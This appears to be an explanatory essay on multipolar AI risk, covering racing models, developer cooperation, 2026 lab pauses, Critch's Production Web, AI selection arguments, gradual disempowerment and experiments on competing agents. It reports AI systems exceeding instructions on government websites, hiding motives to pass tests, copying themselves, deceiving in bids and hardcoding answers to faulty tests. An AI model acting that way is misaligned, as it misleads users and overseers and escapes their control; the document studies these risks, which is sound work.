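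One reader of the talk objected that cooperation is different from friendship. A friend cares about the other person for their own sake, while someone who is loyal only for the benefits will turn on an ally as soon as the benefits stop. Human evolution produced real friendship, but a clever AI could get the same practical benefits by planning. Millidge mostly agreed, replying that competition can produce goodness but not reliably, and that cooperation among AIs might not include humans. Another reader suggested that humans evolved goodness toward others of similar power, and that their treatment of other species is not encouraging.

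The argument therefore gives more reason to expect order among powerful AIs than to expect them to look after anyone weaker. Similarly, helpfulness in Lo and Zhao's model lasts only while people can reward it. Millidge suggests giving as many AIs as possible values that overlap with people's, so that they have a reason to band together against the few that want something else. This would work best early, while those few are still weak.

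## When does a race between AI developers become a race to the bottom on safety?

On a small scale, AI companies already risk losing to less careful competitors. While a company spends another week testing a new model, a rival may release a better one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this choice mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. They found that the danger depends mostly on how much a team can gain by skipping precautions and how much it would mind losing. To their surprise, they also found that teams may take greater risks when they know more about each other.

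### How the model works

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Only the winner's level of safety affects the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

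A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, a weak team can rarely beat a strong one by dropping precautions, but if µ is 0.1, skill hardly matters. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

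### Two hostile teams

Suppose two teams have µ = 1.5 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Both teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/1.5. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by εs/1.5. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. With n teams, s = µ/(en), or 1 (complete safety) if the formula gives more than 1.

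Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, each sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses 0.6 and a team with 0.8 chooses 0.4. The weaker team chooses less safety because it is unlikely to win without taking risks. The stronger team wins, with a 40 per cent risk of disaster. The average risk across all the capabilities the teams might have is 50 per cent.

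If both teams' capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.8. If the leader sets its safety at 0.4, its rival could overtake it only by dropping below zero safety, which is impossible, so the leader has no reason to cut safety further. The risk is then 60 per cent. If the capabilities were 1.4 and 0.2, the leader could choose complete safety and still win. Races with public information are therefore very dangerous when the teams are close and safe when one is far ahead, and the average risk is 52 per cent.

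The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less hostile teams always take fewer risks. Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and just over 1 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks then, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

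### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In every row of the table, the race is safest when the teams have no information about capabilities. If two teams know they are equally capable, each can guarantee a win by taking slightly fewer precautions than the other, so they undercut each other until no precautions remain. A team with no information only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting precautions by the same amount, so it has less reason to cut them.

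Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to keep their capabilities secret where skill or enmity is high, and to share more where both are low. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. This is a serious drawback because the teams would often want an agreement. If the two hostile teams both chose complete safety, each would have an even chance of success, worth 0.5. In equilibrium, each expects 0.375 if neither knows anything about capabilities, and only 0.25 on average if each knows its own. Like Alexander's fish farmers, they are in a multipolar trap, and both would welcome a binding rule.

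Once the teams' capabilities are public, a fully hostile team that knows it is behind gets nothing whether or not the leader is careful. So it has no reason to sign a safety agreement unless the agreement also gives it a share of what the winner gains.

The information in these calculations is only about which team is ahead. Teams in the model cannot check a rival's precautions, and no court can punish a team for skipping them. The model also has a single finish line and no small accidents that could frighten the teams before they reach it. It is best read as describing a race in which nobody can make or enforce a promise.

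### Could developers cooperate?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make cooperation easier. Developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another (high trust), gain a lot if all act responsibly (shared upside) and lose a lot if none do (shared downside). They are also more likely to cooperate when they would lose little by being careful while others are careless (low exposure) and gain little by being careless while others are careful (low advantage).

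Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two developers get 4 each if both are careful and 2 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 5 and the careful one gets 1. Each then does better by rushing, whatever the other does. But if angry customers reduced the payoff from rushing alone to 3, each would do better by being careful if it thought the other was more likely than not to be careful too. If the payoff from being the only careful one also rose from 1 to 1.5, anything more than a one in three chance that the other would be careful would be enough. Small changes in payoffs can therefore make the better choice depend on how much the developers trust each other to be careful.

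Askell and colleagues also want to correct mistaken beliefs, such as that safety risks can be ignored or that developers' interests conflict more than they do. They think people pay too much attention to relative gains, or who comes out ahead, when everyone could gain. In the precipice model, a team that stopped caring about relative gains would have an enmity of zero and no reason to skip precautions. Misunderstandings may be especially harmful between countries with different languages and cultures.

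Aviation provides some evidence that competition need not lower safety standards. Will Hunt studied how the industry adopts AI, and Gupta (2020) summarises the preliminary finding as a gentle race to the top on safety. Companies gain experience with uses such as route planning and predicting when parts will need maintenance before they use AI in flight controls. Trade and travel also depend on countries accepting each other's safety standards.

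Aviation shows that rivals don't always cut corners, but it has advantages that AI development lacks. Regulators decide which aircraft may fly, so an airline cannot get ahead by using an unapproved control system. AI developers also cannot always confine early mistakes to harmless uses, because a general-purpose system may cause trouble while they are still training or testing it.

### OpenAI's pauses

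Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that in 2026 OpenAI halted development twice in three months. The first halt followed a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face, which raised fears that the industry was losing control of its systems. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a further reason for caution: early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

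The second pause covered the training of OpenAI's latest models. It came hours after the company disclosed on 25 September that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents found developer keys for a Department of Education system. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Neither case appeared to involve non-public information. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

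A leading company can therefore stop training for a while without waiting for its rivals to stop too. But OpenAI acted after things had gone wrong, and it meant the pause to be temporary. In the precipice model, a leader can use its lead to work on safety and still win. These pauses fit that pattern and provide little evidence about whether a company would stay paused once its rivals had caught up.

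OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Holding it back may have cost more than the pause, because the company gave up sales of a model it had already built. But customers may not want an agent that exceeds its authority, and OpenAI was already short of computing power. Earlier that month it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. By November it had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

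OpenAI did not seem to think it could slow down alone for long. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described fully rigorous safety arguments as a goal it could not yet meet.

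The next day, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House, making voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the government was considering making them binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Audits could help companies trust one another, but because the accord is voluntary, a company can drop its promises when a rival gets close. President Trump had said days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

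### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, went further in its public arguments. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

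*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. It quotes Amodei's explanation that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

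A six-week delay is a large part of a lead of a few months, so it is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a company can choose to slow down. Investors did not obviously punish the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors may have admired the caution, or they may have thought the delay would hardly matter.

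Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, thought the delay would barely postpone dangerous AI capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of two to three days, which the group suspects is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

One can also read this estimate in Anthropic's favour. If six weeks of extra work on security and alignment delays a company's capabilities by only a few days, rivals have less to gain by skipping such work. That would be good for safety within each company. But so short a delay would give the world little extra time to prepare, and the need for that time was a large part of Amodei's own case for slowing down.

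Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers would lose little by waiting, because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop.

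A commenter on StanislavKrym's post objected that such criticism overlooks Anthropic's other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This matters for judging Anthropic's sincerity, but critics can accept it and still doubt that the slowdown is large enough.

### Is Anthropic racing?

Häggström describes Anthropic as taking part in an extraordinarily dangerous race towards superintelligence, mainly against OpenAI. Amodei defends taking part by arguing that a careful company can start a "race to the top". He means setting an example that rivals feel pressure to follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic has asked new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always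 take more interest in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is real, and that a leading company pulls others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include the effect of reputation, but it is easy to add. Suppose a good reputation wins back a quarter of the speed that a team gives up for safety. In the formulas, this is the same as raising µ from 1.5 to 2. For two fully hostile teams, the risk falls from 25 per cent to zero if neither team knows either capability, but only from 52 to 42 per cent if both teams know both. If reputation won back all the lost speed, every team would take precautions.

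The evidence that reputation has much effect comes largely from Amodei, who has an interest in the answer. Outsiders can check one example, in which Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and the White House accord later recommended similar steps for the industry. However, a developer gives up less by copying an evaluation scheme than by matching a long delay.

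### Limits that apply to everyone

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. Only if that failed would he resume research, and then slowly.

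A country that slows down might lose less of its lead than this suggests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal American methods, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. They also describe an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. These employees evidently did not expect their companies to control the pace separately.

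OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI. One limit would use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other methods. Companies could make their models' perplexity worse without making the models less capable. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect progress made outside pretraining.

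In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64 to 19 per cent and uses more for customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think even this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

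Their plan relies on companies to disclose how they use their computers and on independent auditors to check the figures. Each company could then see that its rivals were keeping to the limit, an assurance missing from the precipice model. But the disclosures might also reveal who was ahead, which is dangerous in a close race. Auditors could reduce that danger by confirming that every company was below the limit without publishing the details.

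## Could automated markets push humans aside without a war or a rogue AI?

Limits on a few AI developers would not cover the thousands of companies that buy their products. Andrew Critch worried that these companies could automate themselves one sensible step at a time, until the economy no longer needed or served people. He describes such a future in a story called the Production Web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

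Competing software firms sell an assistant that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also run their staff directly and settle quarrels. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software. The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Builders, power companies and robot factories eventually form a network that needs nothing from outside. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including work on the software itself, and the remaining workers leave with generous retirement packages.

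At first people do well, because the network sells them goods very cheaply. But its companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Antitrust law doesn't help, because it is based on harm to consumers, who are benefiting from low prices. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people can no longer survive.

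Alexander had described something similar in 2016 as an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. Critch credits him and adds an account of why it might not matter much which companies or people did what.

### Changing who does what

The story above is version 1a, in which software replaces managers first. Versions 1b and 1c also end in extinction. In 1b, software replaces engineers first, and a company later extends it to management. In 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on how each company's spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries copy them or lose importance. People ask their governments to shut the network down, but that would mean civil war against the companies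 and everyone who depends on them.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is an example. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to leave it. Similarly, Critch thinks that changing the conditions under which all AI companies compete might be easier than fixing or closing a single one. Competition keeps the process moving toward the same outcome, because companies eventually automate whatever machines do faster, in whatever order.

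Such processes can also be useful. Critch supports a proposal for private regulators to compete to solve AI safety problems, which could protect society whichever regulator found the solutions.

Critch wrote all three endings, so their similarity is not evidence that a real economy would end the same way. One reader objected that the stories assume companies always make the most efficient change, when large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel. In version 1c, the reporting rules fail because countries undercut one another, so an agreement among the largest economies might keep the rules working.

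### Where do the shareholders lose out?

In the comments below the post, Christiano asked why any of these companies would harm its owners. A company whose AI served its shareholders faithfully would also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, and its shareholders could still decide what to do with the proceeds. If oxygen ran short, an AI working for people who need to breathe would try as hard to secure oxygen as other AIs try to secure electricity. This is the strategy-stealing assumption applied to companies, and Christiano asked which decision would make it fail.

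To show how automated markets could push humans aside, Critch describes a company run by an AI chief executive. At first the board meets the AI regularly and corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch treats alignment, the degree to which an AI does what people want, as something that can decline gradually. If each decision kept 99.99 per cent of what the owners wanted and the losses compounded, about 37 per cent would remain after ten thousand decisions.

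Christiano replied that this AI is simply misaligned. An AI that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting away from what they want is a central example of what alignment researchers try to prevent. The errors would also compound only if they kept going in the same direction and nobody corrected them, and a loyal AI would presumably try to avoid that.

They also disagreed about costs. Critch accepted that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but he thought that companies interested only in growth could pull ahead early. Christiano considered someone who saves 95 per cent of their income in an economy where the average is 99 per cent. He estimated that this person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. (If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is nearer a third.)

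Critch then suggested that the growth-seekers would work together. Suppose two rival countries both want to preserve human values, but a business culture focused only on growth takes hold in one, and the other copies it to keep up. Because the growth-seeking parts of both economies share one simple goal, they might cooperate better than the countries do, and eventually overwhelm both countries. Christiano didn't see why they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would lose money and competition would drive it out of business. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies that served people could make the same agreement.

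Christiano and Critch left their disagreement unresolved. Christiano thought that preserving human values is too small a disadvantage for competition to wear them away, unless it proves hard to make each AI do what its owner wants. Critch thought that failures to cooperate would make it a large disadvantage by default. Christiano's argument about shareholders is stronger, since Critch never identified a decision in which a faithful AI ruins its owners.

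People who own no shares would instead have to rely on governments. Carl Shulman, who also joined the discussion, expected governments to act. He said that the United States, its main allies and China produce about two-fifths of the world's output, and that such powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than human extinction. He added that honest AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders that the leaders would die too. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 per cent.

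### Does natural selection apply to AI systems?

Natural selection could produce companies that pursue growth against their owners' wishes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three, since companies adapt them to different jobs, developers reuse old designs and data, and rivals copy whatever sells. Web browsers have already evolved in this sense. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser that now runs on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

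Hendrycks expects this process to produce selfish AI systems, meaning systems that act in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. Similarly, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options and will tend to do better. An AI that is awkward to switch off is more likely to stay on, and supervisors stop checking an AI's work after months without a mistake. Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build considerate systems, less considerate ones will outcompete them.

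In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, but people have bred many kinds to be meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or not letting them breed. AI developers likewise choose which models to build, release and withdraw, so GPT-5 did not emerge from GPT-4 through competition in the wild.

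A standard formula that Hendrycks cites, the Price equation, makes the disagreement clearer. In its simplest form, it gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next as

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies that each individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all AI systems are deceptive, and each honest one leaves one copy. If each deceptive system leaves 1.2 copies because it wins more customers, the deceptive share rises to 55 per cent. If testers catch enough of them to cut this to 0.8, it falls to 44 per cent. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they cannot tell us which way the trait will go.

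An AI might pass the tests by hiding its motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so selection cannot have made it selfish. This is a fair point against Hendrycks, though they admit it would be little comfort in a catastrophe. They don't think controlled breeding guarantees safety either, since an army could breed AI systems to kill. They agree with Hendrycks that systems which "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, would be a grave danger.

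In 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, revived the dispute with *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their objections to comparing AI with domestic animals. Farmers bred animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which did not make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. Many people can also modify a freely available model, so a system that its developer bred for obedience may later be selected for holding users' attention or evading filters.

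Boudry answers that thousands of separate breeders made the many kinds of dog, and that chess computers have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. He compares AI designed to be addictive with cigarettes, which are harmful because companies wanted to make money. This is a good reply to the claim that AI will evolve a will to dominate. But it gives no reason to worry less about the Production Web, where the breeders are companies competing for profit, since cigarettes killed smokers without anyone losing control of the product.

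Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and may therefore miss rare disasters. For example, a hypothetical AI that fails catastrophically once in a million tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 100,000 tests without a failure, but would fail about a thousand times over a billion tasks. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems broke into computers to copy themselves. They say that this self-copying is not yet the result of evolution, but that it would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

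If that happened, Boudry would expect a long contest like the one with computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades but not eliminated. He notes that predators rarely wipe out their prey, but concedes that early humans wiped out several large animal species. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot act on the difference between breeding and uncontrolled evolution until someone defines measurable thresholds.

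### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose control to AI systems that do exactly as their users ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and all three need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. If AI removes the need for human work and thought, deliberate steering also becomes weaker.

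American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Most people have money to spend because their work is useful to someone. Companies that require human approval for each decision will be slower than their rivals. Employing people also involves payroll taxes and safety rules that do not apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI.

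Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. The first resembles Alder's position beside Birch, and the second is similar to how the Production Web ends.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An idea that ruins the communities that hold it therefore tends to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. An early and mostly harmless case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and later models, including some from other companies,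 learned from those posts and can now imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator has to fear a coup. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to have a similar effect, and AI surveillance and weapons to make protest less effective. The comparison has limits, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although its government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes.

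### How one loss leads to another

Protecting people from one of these systems could leave them more dependent on another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would keep their spending power but rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help only if AI-made propaganda did not sway them. If the government policed that propaganda, it would gain power over what voters believed. Companies that profited from automation could also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

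Kulveit and colleagues argue that these protections could fail together, but they do not estimate how likely that is. The same connections can also work in people's favour, as when many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising. But governments still needed their citizens then, so this is weak evidence of how they would act if they no longer did.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully. Most limits on AI would reduce profits, which gives companies and countries a reason to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping AI from pushing humans aside. They also cite a 2024 estimate by Critch of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most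 of that risk between 2030 and 2040.

Later papers have examined the steps of this argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces how widespread use of AI could leave people without jobs and unable to afford to survive. Because nobody intends this outcome and no single system causes it, the paper concludes that much of the work of preventing it has to happen after developers release their systems, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

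*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many small harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. It finds that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, because companies lose customers when people lose their wages, and a government facing mass unemployment might halt automation while voters can still make it do so. In the Production Web scenario, companies can sell to one another, which addresses the loss of customers but does not explain why voters would wait so long.

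### Alignment, institutions or competition?

Several things have to go wrong together in these stories. One reader of Critch's post said the Production Web would no longer be plausible if people became much better at either aligning AI or coordinating, and Critch agreed. It may therefore be more useful to ask which fix would work than which failure is the real cause, and evidence could help answer the first question.

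The owners of an automated company could test its AI for a failure of alignment by giving it an instruction that would hurt the business, such as closing a profitable plant or paying out the company's reserves. They could also check whether it tells them bad news without being asked. If AI systems pass such tests and people still lose influence, making each system more obedient will not solve the problem.

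If competition is to blame, companies with many rivals should drop human approval sooner than a local water monopoly, and those that keep it should lose customers. If monopolies drop it just as fast, the reason may be that supervision is tedious and expensive. Boards' reactions to a proposed rule requiring human approval everywhere would also be evidence, since boards trapped like Alexander's fish farmers would welcome the rule and boards gaining from the race would oppose it.

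Comparing countries that use similar AI but have different rules on ownership, tax and voting would show how much institutions matter. If people keep their influence in some of these countries without the economy falling behind, good institutions may be enough. If companies leave those countries for places with looser rules, as in version 1c, countries will struggle to solve the problem alone.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These figures could show that people were losing influence, though not why. Wages would be a poor early warning because, in a simplified projection in their paper, they rise during the first stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

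## What have experiments with competing AI agents found?

Researchers have made AI agents compete for customers, contracts or a shared budget, though they can't test how a whole economy of AI companies would affect people. The agents lied more in some experiments and cooperated more in others, depending largely on what earned a reward and which model ran them.

### Training models to win an audience

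In "Moloch's Bargain", El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

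El and Zou compared each trained model with the same model before training. With the second method, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's 55.9 per cent of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Llama's campaign statements won 54.9 per cent of the time, and disinformation in them rose from 5.08 to 6.41 per cent. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 per cent of the time, and disinformation in them rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate under both methods.

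The paper's best-known figures make these changes look larger because they are percentage increases on small starting rates. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media is a change from about one post in 60 to one in 21. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent.

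Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. When El and Zou described the simulated audience members by age, income and education instead of by life story, disinformation in campaign statements no longer rose on average, but populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales pitches still did. Under the first method, Qwen misrepresented products more often, but its sales barely rose.

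This experiment tests what happens when developers train a model against a competitive reward. Comparing the model with ones trained on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the harm comes from pursuing the audience's approval and how much from the extra training.

Agents may also lie without any such training. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bid for contracts from a client who could not see their weaknesses. Even when the agents had not been given permission to deceive, 84 to 94 per cent of their bids contained a falsehood, depending on the model. Each agent then reviewed a session and rewrote its own instructions once. GPT-5's success rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, while its rate of deception, which had little room to rise, went from 94 to 98 per cent. The paper describes deception as the strategy that evolution favours, but each agent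 only revised its own instructions once, and there was no selection among variants. Agents guided towards honesty could also win. Gemini won every contract that way, although it still sometimes deceived.

Under the same pressure, some models mislead much more than others. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents running on five companies' models wrote product descriptions under instructions that mentioned neither rivals nor honesty. How far their claims went beyond their own evidence varied about tenfold between models. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classed 12.6 per cent of 2,583 emails between trading agents as misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims. More capable models were no more or less likely to send misaligned emails. Agents misled others more when their stock was low or when someone had just misled them, but the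 rate fell as the simulation went on.

### Cheating by example

Bad behaviour can also spread by imitation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the test expected.

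Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

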